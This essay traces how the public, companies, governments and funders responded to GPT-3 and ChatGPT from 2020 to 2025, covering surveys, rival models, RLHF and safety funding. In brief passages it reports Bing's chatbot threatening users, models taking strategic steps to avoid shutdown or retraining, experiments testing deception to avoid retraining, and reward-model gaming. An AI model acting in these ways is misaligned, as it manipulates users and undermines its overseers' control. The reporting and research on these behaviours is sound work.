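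Concern rose by one point between the 2021 and December 2022 surveys, and by 14 between December 2022 and 2023. The December 2022 survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's release, too early to capture much of the reaction. The surveys cannot measure GPT-3's effect on public opinion, because the first took place seventeen months after the paper. In 2021 Pew's researchers explained AI to respondents as programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, and did not mention writing. In June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, almost the same as in 2023.

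Many people were uneasy about AI before ChatGPT, but for reasons that had little to do with losing control of it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that job losses were already among the main reasons for concern in 2021. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* describes a poll of 125,000 people in 121 countries that same year, in which 28 percent expected AI mostly to harm people in their country over the next 20 years and 39 percent expected it mostly to help.

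### How long rivals took to catch up

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier counts a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text, uses all its parameters for every token and took at least 10^23 operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. By September 2022, 13 models met this definition. The table shows five models on roughly GPT-3's scale.

| Model | Developer | Announced or published | Who could use it before ChatGPT |
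|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | Some consumers, in a limited app from August 2022 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | Nobody outside the company |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | Nobody outside the company |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international research project | July 2022 | Anyone with enough computing power |

The response was faster than the publication dates suggest. In October 2020 Branwen could find no rival with more than 17 billion parameters, and thought that DeepMind did not really believe in scaling. By December, DeepMind had finished Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and performed better than GPT-3, but it kept the model secret for a year. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months earlier, and thinks it waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

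Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind's scaling work began soon after he arrived. The people behind it wanted large language models for alignment research. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Branwen was therefore wrong about at least part of DeepMind, because published papers revealed little about the company's work.

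Google's own researchers were slower. Cottier estimates that they took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, which they did with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. Both companies already had enough engineers, text and computing power in May 2020. Cottier thinks they mainly lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. Branwen gave the same explanation at the time, and it seems correct for Google.

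Organisations with less money struggled to afford a model like GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, more than twice Branwen's figure, and that failed and preliminary runs brought the total to $49 million, with a 90 percent range of $15 million to $130 million. EleutherAI, the volunteer group that set out to copy GPT-3, got free computing from the cloud company CoreWeave but only managed to train a model with 20 billion parameters.

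Meta replicated GPT-3, or nearly did. *OPT* (2022) presents a family of models, the largest of which has 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3, and reports comparable performance. A team of 11 built it for about $6 million in computing. The cost was that low mostly because newer Nvidia chips were up to six times more efficient. Cottier therefore estimated that replicating GPT-3 took 23 months but, after a reader objected, conceded that OPT probably should not have counted as a successful replication. If so, nobody managed to deliberately copy GPT-3 and publish the result within two years, although several companies had built something better.

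It is harder to say how many of these models exist because of GPT-3. Cottier's best guess is that it brought forward the scaling work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* also estimates how early GPT-3 arrived, by averaging three answers:

- The average trend in computing power for AI training would have reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months later (weight 30 percent).
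- Allowing for the fact that leading models often use ten times more than the trend, the date would have been July 2020, two months later (weight 50 percent).
- One researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed others in this direction about a year early, so 12 months (weight 20 percent).

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9, or about 11 months. Most of that comes from the first answer, which Cottier considers the less relevant of the two trend estimates because nobody expected the most expensive model in the world to be an average one. By the second estimate alone, GPT-3 was only 2 months early. The 11-month figure shouldn't be given much weight, but by all three answers, other companies would have built such models by about 2022 anyway.

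Cottier also ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software. The press coverage raised little public concern but may have done more to encourage competitors, though Cottier could not separate its effect on DeepMind and Google from that of the paper itself or inside knowledge.

### Why Google and Meta kept their models from the public

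Google had a working chatbot in 2021 but did not bring it to market. Six current and former employees of Google and Meta, interviewed for the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (January 2023), said the main reason was fear of bad publicity. People in the industry remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016. Users had prompted it to praise Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

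Google also had commercial reasons not to add chat to its search engine, which its employees had proposed for years. A search page has room for advertisements among its many links, while a chatbot gives a single answer. Google might also be liable if that answer was harmful or copied from someone else's work, and language models routinely got facts wrong. One former researcher said many people inside the company were nervous about giving one authoritative answer to every question.

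Meta was less reluctant, and its experience suggests that the fear was reasonable. Its chatbot BlenderBot, released in August 2022, made racist comments. Meta defended it and left it online, but few people were interested. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe". It changed the subject if a user mentioned religion, for example. In November Meta released Galactica, a model for summarising scientific research, and withdrew it after three days because critics found its summaries inaccurate and sometimes biased. ChatGPT appeared less than two weeks later, made errors of the same kind, and had a million users within five days.

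Timnit Gebru, whom Google had dismissed over a paper criticising large language models, doubted that caution was the real reason for the delay. She told the newspaper that people who warned about harms had never had any power at Google, and that the company lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Both accounts can be true, because Google feared embarrassment, but that fear held it back only as long as search was safe. Once ChatGPT seemed to threaten search, Google proposed a faster review process for new AI products. Employees explaining why their company fell behind a competitor also have some reason to present the delay as responsible.

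Very little of this caution was about preventing an AI catastrophe. Anthropic held back Claude because its chief executive worried about a race between laboratories, but the Google and Meta employees talked about bias, false statements and legal liability. In either case, almost nobody outside the companies could try the most capable language models of 2021 and early 2022, so most people had no way of knowing how far the technology had advanced beyond the voice assistants on their phones.

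In a May 2022 essay, Branwen predicted that large companies would remain "too terrified of PR" to let people use their models directly, and that start-ups would produce the striking applications. Several of Google's leading researchers were already leaving to found such start-ups, including Character.AI and Cohere. Branwen later called the prediction about large companies the essay's most important wrong prediction, but it was accurate until ChatGPT.

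### What governments wrote, and whether GPT-3 mattered

When governments regulate technology, they usually regulate how companies sell or use it. Shevlane points out that this left a gap in AI, because researchers could build a powerful system and share it publicly before any such rule applied. The European Commission's proposed AI Act, published in April 2021, followed this usual approach and sorted AI systems by purpose. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and impose strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Companies offering a chatbot would mostly just need to tell people that they were talking to a machine.

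GPT-3 did not fit this scheme because it had no particular purpose. The same model could write advertisements or screen job applications, depending on the prompt. The Commission had settled on its approach in a white paper in February 2020, three months before GPT-3. The proposal that followed in April 2021 had no category for general-purpose systems.

The member states' governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, took up the question in late November 2021. Slovenia, which was chairing the talks, proposed an article on "general purpose AI systems", meaning those that perform widely applicable functions such as translation, answering questions, and recognising images or speech. Supplying such a system would not by itself bring a company under the law, but a business that put it to a high-risk use would have to comply. France, which chaired the talks next, proposed some duties for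 the companies that make these systems. The Council's agreed position, adopted on 6 December 2022, kept a version of that idea but left the details for later.

GPT-3 may well have influenced this change, since it fits the new category closely. But cloud companies had been selling general tools for recognising speech and images for years, and those raised the same legal difficulty. The negotiators were deciding whether the maker or the user of a system should bear the cost of compliance, not whether people might lose control of it.

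The US Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, later an investor in Anthropic, as its chair. Its final report, published in March 2021, runs to more than 700 pages and is mostly about competition with China. The commissioners wanted the government to double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also recommended a public commitment that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In a short passage, they acknowledged that progress towards more general AI could come in leaps, and that new techniques might be necessary to keep such systems aligned with human goals. They advised the government to monitor this progress and invest as needed.

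The British government made the strongest statement about AI risk. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 states that the government takes the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously, and that this concern is not limited to the fringes of the field. The strategy assigned officials to assess long-term risks and promised closer monitoring of AI progress. But Britain had reasons other than GPT-3 to include this passage, since DeepMind was based in London, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and its counterpart at Cambridge had been making the same argument long before GPT-3. The passage also had little effect on policy at first. In July 2022 ministers proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, with no new law.

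The strongest government action of the period came in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train large models, and of the equipment for making them. Officials justified the controls by citing China's military and its surveillance of its own people, concerns that could have led to the same policy without GPT-3.

GPT-3's influence on governments is easier to see in the large models that some of them helped to fund, though the sums were small by government standards. French research agencies provided about €3 million in computing on a state supercomputer to train BLOOM. In China, Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute, helped to develop PanGu-α, an early Chinese model similar to GPT-3. Cottier found no publicly known GPT-3-like model that a state laboratory had built alone, and thinks governments preferred to sponsor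 organisations that already had the expertise.

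## Why did ChatGPT mobilise people when GPT-3 had not?

More than a million people used ChatGPT in the five days after OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, while GPT-3's API had tens of thousands of developers after seventeen months. A leap in ability cannot explain the difference, because OpenAI had been selling access to very similar models for most of 2022. Several earlier products had some of ChatGPT's features but not others, which makes it possible to check the usual explanations one at a time.

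### How many people used it

In the best-known estimate of ChatGPT's early growth, analysts at the bank UBS calculated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023 (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*). They relied on Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. Picciano (2023), in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, reproduces a New York Times column from the same week in which Kevin Roose reported that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, according to two people who knew OpenAI's own numbers.

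Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusted the lower figure more, because Similarweb infers traffic partly from people who have installed certain browser extensions. Another reason for doubt is that UBS was counting visitors to a website, some of whom probably found the service overloaded or never signed up. Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says* says that UBS estimated 123 million unique visitors a month, up 116 percent on the month before. Dividing 123 million by 2.16 gives about 57 million, the number of "users" that ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) reports for the end of December.

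That might explain the gap between the monthly totals, but not the gap between the daily ones. Similarweb's data showed about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, while Roose's sources counted roughly five million visits. Every visitor makes at least one visit, so there should be at least as many visits as visitors. Unless the sources defined a visit unusually narrowly, Similarweb's figure was more than double the true number. Scaling UBS's monthly estimates down by the same factor gives 40 to 50 million, so the true number for January was probably closer to 30 million than 100 million.

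Even 30 million was hundreds of times more than the number of developers using GPT-3. Other people had used GPT-3 through apps, of which there were more than 300 by March 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. Many of these users probably didn't know which company's model was writing the text.

### OpenAI did not expect it

OpenAI released ChatGPT in a hurry. It had planned to launch GPT-4, a much stronger model, in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November, according to Roose, executives told staff to get a chatbot ready in two weeks, using an older model. Some executives feared that a rival would release one first, and they also wanted user feedback before GPT-4. Some employees thought a chatbot built on two-year-old technology would bore people.

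*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) draws on interviews with four people who had worked on ChatGPT, all of whom were surprised by its popularity. A private test had gone well, but Liam Fedus knew that many earlier attempts at a general chatbot had failed. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said of ChatGPT's popularity, "we don't understand. We don't know." In December 2022 Greg Brockman tweeted that the service had two million users, and Sam Altman asked him to delete the tweet because he thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth.

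Altman said in an interview in January 2023 that the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT "should have been predictable", and that he wanted to work out why he had misjudged it. He was right about the technology, since OpenAI had published nearly all of the method ten months earlier. But three similar releases had attracted little interest, so the company's low expectations were reasonable.

### Opening the API changed little

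For most of GPT-3's history, people needed OpenAI's approval to use it directly, which seems an obvious reason why so few did. OpenAI removed the waiting list on 18 November 2021. Developers in supported countries could then sign up and start at once, and they could try the model on a web page called the Playground without writing code.

No surge in use or interest followed. In its announcement, OpenAI (2021) reported "tens of thousands" of developers, the same phrase it had used in March. Neither tweets about generative AI nor searches for OpenAI rose sharply that winter.

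The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI had made GPT-3 available to developers and not to the general public. Users paid for what they generated once their free credit ran out. OpenAI reviewed apps before they launched and banned several kinds of content, including political campaigning and adult material. In July 2020, when Twitter was full of GPT-3's poems, people who wanted to try it could only join a waiting list. By the time OpenAI removed the list sixteen months later, most of that interest had faded.

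### Meta's free chatbot

ChatGPT offered free access through a chat window. Meta's BlenderBot 3 had done the same since 5 August 2022, nearly four months before ChatGPT's release. BlenderBot 3 ran on a version of OPT-175B, Meta's near-copy of GPT-3, and could search the internet, which ChatGPT at first could not.

Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported 70,000 conversations in the first few days, or roughly 17,500 a day. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later analysed 227,637 conversations up to 17 November. If those include the first 70,000, the rest average about 1,600 a day. The later total leaves out people who did not agree to share their data, so the real decline was probably less steep. Meta admitted only adults in the United States, but there are well over 200 million of them, so that can't account for a difference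 of this size.

The press mostly covered BlenderBot's worst answers. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that it repeated anti-Semitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Users who gave feedback flagged only about 0.1 percent of messages as inappropriate. Yann LeCun complained of the opposite fault, that BlenderBot was boring, and Meta AI accepted that avoiding sensitive subjects might make it less engaging for a while. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that ChatGPT, by contrast, would write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress or compare God to a flyswatter.

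A more basic difference is that Meta had built BlenderBot for small talk. Meta advertised the bot's personality, empathy and ability to chat about healthy recipes. People used ChatGPT to write essays, explain homework and fix computer code. BlenderBot's failure therefore shows that a free chat window is not enough, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT could have succeeded without one.

### Training a model to follow requests

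GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out, and instruction tuning largely fixed this. Of all the differences between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, instruction tuning has the best-measured effect, because OpenAI's alignment team tested it on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three steps.

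1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some of which came from users of the API and the rest from the contractors themselves. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
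3. The language model answered 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that it would score higher. A penalty kept it close to the version from the first step, because a model that pursues a score too hard tends to find answers that score well without being good.

The reward model gives every answer a number, r, and turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

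P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises an answer's chance to 73 percent. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices the contractors made. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs to learn from, so each ranking supplies much more information than a single comparison.

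Contractors then compared InstructGPT's answers with GPT-3's on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, with a margin of error of three points. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The additional training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. When working from a text the user supplied, such as a document to summarise, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its answers and GPT-3 in 41 percent.

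Anyone who knew how to write a good prompt could already get part of this improvement from GPT-3. When the researchers put well-chosen examples in front of each request to GPT-3, the preference for InstructGPT fell from 85 to 71 percent. On the reward model's scale, its lead shrank from about 1.7 points to 0.9, so good prompting closed roughly half the gap. Experienced users of GPT-3 would therefore have noticed a moderate improvement, and newcomers who simply typed a question a much larger one.

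Most of the judges were the same contractors whose preferences had shaped InstructGPT, but a separate group who had produced no training data preferred it about as often. InstructGPT was still no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests, sometimes accepted false premises, and usually obeyed harmful requests. When the researchers asked it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

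Developers could use instruction-following models long before ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) notes that early versions had been on the API for more than a year when they became the default in January 2022. For the next ten months, anyone who signed up got a model that followed requests, but very few people signed up.

ChatGPT's makers have never claimed it was much more capable than earlier models. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Heaven that its scores on standard tests were not substantially different, but that it was easier to use and better at working out what people meant. OpenAI had trained it in nearly the same way but added some conversations to the data, which Fedus thought had helped a lot. OpenAI had also given developers an improved model only days before ChatGPT came out, so some of the difference from early 2022 was in the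 model itself.

The table sets ChatGPT beside the three earlier releases.

| Release | Who could use it | Free | Chat window | Did useful work on request | Early use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without a waiting list, November 2021 | Developers in supported countries | Trial credit only | No | With skilful prompting | Tens of thousands of developers |
| InstructGPT as the default, January 2022 | Developers in supported countries | Trial credit only | No | Yes | No visible surge |
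| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Adults in the United States | Yes | Yes | Hardly | 70,000 conversations in the first days |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anyone in supported countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | A million users in five days |

ChatGPT was the first of these systems to combine a useful model with a free chat window, and each of the others had a shortcoming that would put off an ordinary visitor. BlenderBot's case suggests that a useful model was essential. Nobody had released a capable chatbot that cost money from the first day, or a capable free model without a chat window, so there is no way to tell how much the price and the format each contributed.

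The combination probably mattered because it let enthusiasm spread. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling with screenshots of ChatGPT in the days after its release. GPT-3 had produced a similar wave of screenshots in 2020, but few of the people who saw them could make their own. Anyone who saw a ChatGPT screenshot in December 2022 could open the site, try a question and post the answer within a few minutes.

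### The pandemic, the image generators and the panic among rivals

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in the third month of the coronavirus pandemic. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen partly blames the pandemic for how little most people knew about the best AI. They were busy with other things, and a chip shortage meant many researchers couldn't get good hardware. Those who had an opinion usually based it on Alexa or a free translation tool, which were far behind what laboratories had built.

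The pandemic plausibly explains the muted response from governments, since health ministries and treasuries had little attention to spare in 2020. It explains the public's indifference less well. People stuck at home took up new software in enormous numbers, and newspapers covered GPT-3 that summer. BlenderBot also came out after most Americans had gone back to normal life, yet it did no better with the public than GPT-3 had.

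The audience for generative AI grew quickly during 2022. OpenAI gave 200 people early access to its image generator DALL-E 2 that spring and was soon admitting 1,000 more a week. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports that by September more than 1.5 million people were using it to make over two million images a day. Two competing image generators, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, became popular in the same months. In June, after a year of previews, GitHub started selling Copilot, a programming assistant that OpenAI had built from a descendant of GPT-3. So by November many journalists, investors and programmers had used a generative model and been impressed by it. DALL-E's users could also log in to ChatGPT with the OpenAI accounts they already had.

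This must have helped ChatGPT spread, and it may be why ChatGPT reached a million users in five days rather than several weeks. But Meta released both BlenderBot and Galactica, its model for scientific text, to much the same audience, and neither caught on.

Rival companies reacted too late to account for ChatGPT's first few million users, but their reaction explains much of what happened next. Google declared a "code red" and rushed its own products forward. Meta's employees circulated memos to ask for faster approvals, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, and the Chinese search company Baidu prepared a chatbot for March. GPT-3 had led some of these companies to build large models, but it had not threatened anyone's main business. Once millions of people were asking ChatGPT questions they might have put to Google, keeping a model private began to look commercially risky. Coverage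 of each company's response kept the subject in the news for months.

The panic got products released that company lawyers had been holding up for years. But a later note in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* goes too far in claiming that it drove the giants to remove "all the guardrails". Microsoft limited its chatbot to five exchanges per conversation within days of the first bad publicity.

Fear of competitors had started before ChatGPT. OpenAI's executives hurried its release because they thought another company was about to launch a chatbot. At the time, Anthropic was keeping Claude private for fear of starting a race, and nothing suggests that either company knew what the other was thinking.

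### Was ChatGPT a fire alarm?

The reasons given so far explain why people used ChatGPT, but not why some of them became frightened, or why researchers who had known about large language models for years began to warn about them in public. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposed a social reason why such people might stay quiet.

The essay opens with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time. If three such students had acted independently, at least one would have reported it in about 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³ = 0.98), but someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of three that the psychologists tested. A student sitting with two actors who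 ignored the smoke reported it just 10 percent of the time. Each student saw that the others seemed calm and did not want to be the one who panicked over nothing.

Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm solves this problem without providing much information. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he says an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought no event would do the same for artificial general intelligence. People would believe they were waiting for better evidence when they were afraid of embarrassment, and they might wait until it was too late.

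ChatGPT resembled such an alarm in that it gave specialists very little new evidence but gave everyone the same experience at the same time. Its makers say it was hardly more capable than models they already had. Some people in AI safety said it barely changed their timelines but made the short ones feel more real. Researchers who wanted to talk about advanced AI no longer had to begin by describing a product their listeners had never seen.

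There is some evidence that people had been holding back. In the 2022 survey of language researchers by Michael and colleagues, 36 percent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of an all-out nuclear war, but hardly any of them were saying so in public. In October 2023, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*, an essay critical of people who worry about extinction, named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among them. Both had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, which made the worry much harder to dismiss as a fringe interest.

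The comparison with a fire alarm fails in other ways. A fire alarm makes people leave a building, but ChatGPT drew people to AI, and in its first two months it set off a rush of investment, competition between search engines and a dispute over homework. People also disagreed about what it meant. Some thought it showed that general intelligence was near, while others saw a fluent program that made things up. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad might serve as an alarm if people agreed beforehand that it would mean general reasoning was close. People had never agreed on this or any other test when AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and most carried on as before.

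Well before ChatGPT, Grace (2021), who runs the research group AI Impacts, argued that people rarely wait for a single signal before responding, even in real fires. They respond as evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few brave people raise the subject early despite the embarrassment. This describes the spring of 2023 rather well, when several well-known people spoke out one after another, each making it a little easier for the next.

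Yudkowsky was at least partly wrong, because treating the danger as serious became acceptable within a few months in 2023. Americans were as worried in June 2026 as in the summer of 2023, although some had expected the concern to fade when the novelty wore off. His claim holds up better if it means that no event would make people agree on how urgent the danger is or what to do about it. Even people who signed the same warnings in 2023 disagreed about whether companies should stop training larger models.

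Branwen draws a different lesson in notes added later to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, comparing ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Branwen argues that such moments "are impossible to predict", partly because ordinary people don't know what will convince them. Perhaps it would have taken GPT-4, or the personality of a later Claude, to do so. This view fits the history of failed predictions better than Altman's does, because nobody could have told from technical descriptions that ChatGPT would mobilise people when BlenderBot and Galactica had not.

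It was easier to foresee roughly when a product would mobilise people than which product it would be. By late 2022 OpenAI had GPT-4 almost ready and planned to release it with chatbots, Anthropic had Claude, and Google had LaMDA. If OpenAI's executives had not changed that plan in mid-November, a similar release would probably have followed within a few months.

### Six crowded months

Five other events in the six months after ChatGPT's release may also have contributed to the changes of 2023, most of which are credited to ChatGPT.

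| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Microsoft introduces a chatbot for its search engine Bing |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a pause |
| 1 May | The New York Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on extinction |

Several of these events gave people reasons for alarm that ChatGPT had not. Bing's chatbot, already running on a version of GPT-4, threatened some users and told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, where the model behind ChatGPT had scored in the bottom tenth. The open letter asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and Bengio and Elon Musk were among the first to sign. Hinton said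 he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers. He had changed his mind partly because PaLM, a model Google had finished months before ChatGPT, could explain why a joke was funny. The May statement was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

Most of the evidence for a change in attitudes dates from after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the warnings. Pew found a jump in concern in the summer of 2023, and AI Impacts' survey that autumn found that researchers' timelines had shortened, but neither survey can isolate ChatGPT's effect. The little evidence from before March 2023 suggests that ChatGPT alone did not produce much fear of catastrophe. Searches for OpenAI had soared by February, but searches for AI alignment had shown no obvious jump.

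ChatGPT still had a large indirect effect. An earlier open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which Stephen Hawking and Musk signed in 2015, made the news but had little influence on governments. The 2023 letter reached people who had used the technology themselves. Microsoft might also have released its erratic chatbot later if ChatGPT had not just shown how many people wanted one. But GPT-4 was nearly finished before anyone at OpenAI thought of releasing ChatGPT, and would have come out that spring regardless.

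Governments moved quickly once the warnings began. In late March 2023 the British government still wanted to leave AI to existing regulators. On 24 April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on large models, whose initial aim was as much to build up British industry as to study risks. A month later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The extinction statement came out the following week, and on 7 June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. The taskforce turned to testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. The summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that such models could cause catastrophic harm. The White House called in the heads of four AI companies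 on 4 May and obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven in July. President Biden's executive order of 30 October then required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, hundreds of times as many as GPT-3 had needed, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

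## Was the modest response a mistake?

Critics think donors should have spent much more on AI safety after GPT-3. Defenders reply that GPT-3 provided little evidence about when advanced AI would arrive, and that there was not much worth funding. Some people think the response did come but took years to become visible. A separate argument is that louder warnings might have drawn more money into building AI than into making it safe.

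| View | What should have happened if it is right |
|---|---|
| Donors were too slow | Good projects went without money in 2020–2022, and donors later regretted it |
| Restraint was reasonable | Donors with money to spare struggled to find good projects, and research paid off only once models improved |
| The response was delayed | People and organisations that started in 2020–2022 had their main effects several years later |
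| Publicity would have backfired | Warnings attracted more competitors and opponents than safety researchers or useful laws |

Critics and defenders disagree about whether good projects lacked money. A delay is consistent with either view, but it makes an early start more valuable.

### What Open Philanthropy regretted

The critics' best evidence comes from Open Philanthropy's chief executive. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that the foundation had committed about $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, that this rate of spending was "too slow", and that it should have expanded the work earlier. The main reasons he gave for the slow pace were that the foundation had trouble hiring qualified senior people and that its past technical grants had produced disappointing results. He thought it had also been slow to notice that better AI models were making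 such research more useful.

This statement is about spending up to 2024. It doesn't mention GPT-3 or say when the expansion should have begun. Berger's complaint about not noticing the effect of better models fits 2023 and 2024, when researchers could use GPT-4, better than it fits 2020. He was also partly judging his colleagues' decisions, since he had mainly overseen global health until 2023 while Holden Karnofsky led the work on AI. He added that nobody yet knew whether spending faster would work.

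In March 2024, in Open Philanthropy's review of the previous year, Berger acknowledged that it had hired too slowly for its work on global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Its grants in this area grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, but the number of programme staff only doubled. He described the hiring process as "careful and intense", which the foundation could have changed. Good candidates were also scarce. In 2024 the foundation searched externally for an experienced person to run its technical AI grants and failed to find one.

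GPT-3 seems to have had little effect on the foundation's published forecasts. In 2016 Karnofsky gave at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years, by 2036. In 2021 he gave more than a 10 percent chance by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060. If he had thought such AI equally likely to arrive in any of the 20 years, five years without it should have lowered the first figure to about 8 percent (1 − 0.9^(15/20) = 0.076). Keeping it above 10 percent was therefore a small move towards earlier dates, although both 2036 figures are minimums, so the real change could have been larger.

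Karnofsky gave even odds of advanced AI by 2060, the same date as AI researchers surveyed in 2022, though they were asked about a slightly different milestone. He worried more than most of them about what advanced AI would do, but he did not expect it much sooner. A donor who expected it around 2060 had good reason to build the field gradually. A critic who calls that a mistake has to show that GPT-3 should have changed the date, but even professional forecasters who had a year to learn from GPT-3 badly underestimated the next ten months of progress.

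### Too few projects or too little money

Karnofsky explained the case for restraint in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He wrote that there was "no easy translation right now" between money and better odds of a good outcome. In his view, even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not solve the problem, because so few people were working on it and they did not know which actions would help. He cited an informal survey of about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Their estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent.

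Karnofsky (2021) ended the series with *Call to vigilance* instead of the usual call to action, because it was too often unclear whether a given action would help or harm. He advised readers to do whatever was clearly good and otherwise to put themselves in a position to act later.

Other grantmakers described a similar shortage. One alignment researcher wrote in July 2023 that for several years they had complained of a shortage of people and projects rather than money, and that this had reversed only that summer. Peter Favaloro, who took over Open Philanthropy's technical grants in late 2024, said his team had looked for opportunities it was missing and was surprised to find so few excellent, "shovel-ready" projects. The field was much smaller in 2020, so the shortage was probably worse then.

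GPT-3 was also a poor subject for many safety experiments. For example, testing whether a model will deceive its developers to avoid being retrained reveals little unless the model can understand that retraining is coming and work out how deception would prevent it. GPT-3 often failed to understand plain instructions, so honest behaviour would have shown only that it was incapable of such deception. According to Berger, there was some evidence by 2024 that leading models sometimes took strategic steps to avoid being turned off or retrained. He expected technical research to become more productive as models became capable enough for researchers to test specific predictions.

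Karnofsky's account of the opportunities changed in the same direction. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours about dozens of available safety projects (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). One was to train AI systems to do alignment research, which nobody could have seriously attempted with GPT-3. He had joined Anthropic by then and had a financial stake in it through his wife, so he was not a neutral judge of how much useful work there was at AI companies.

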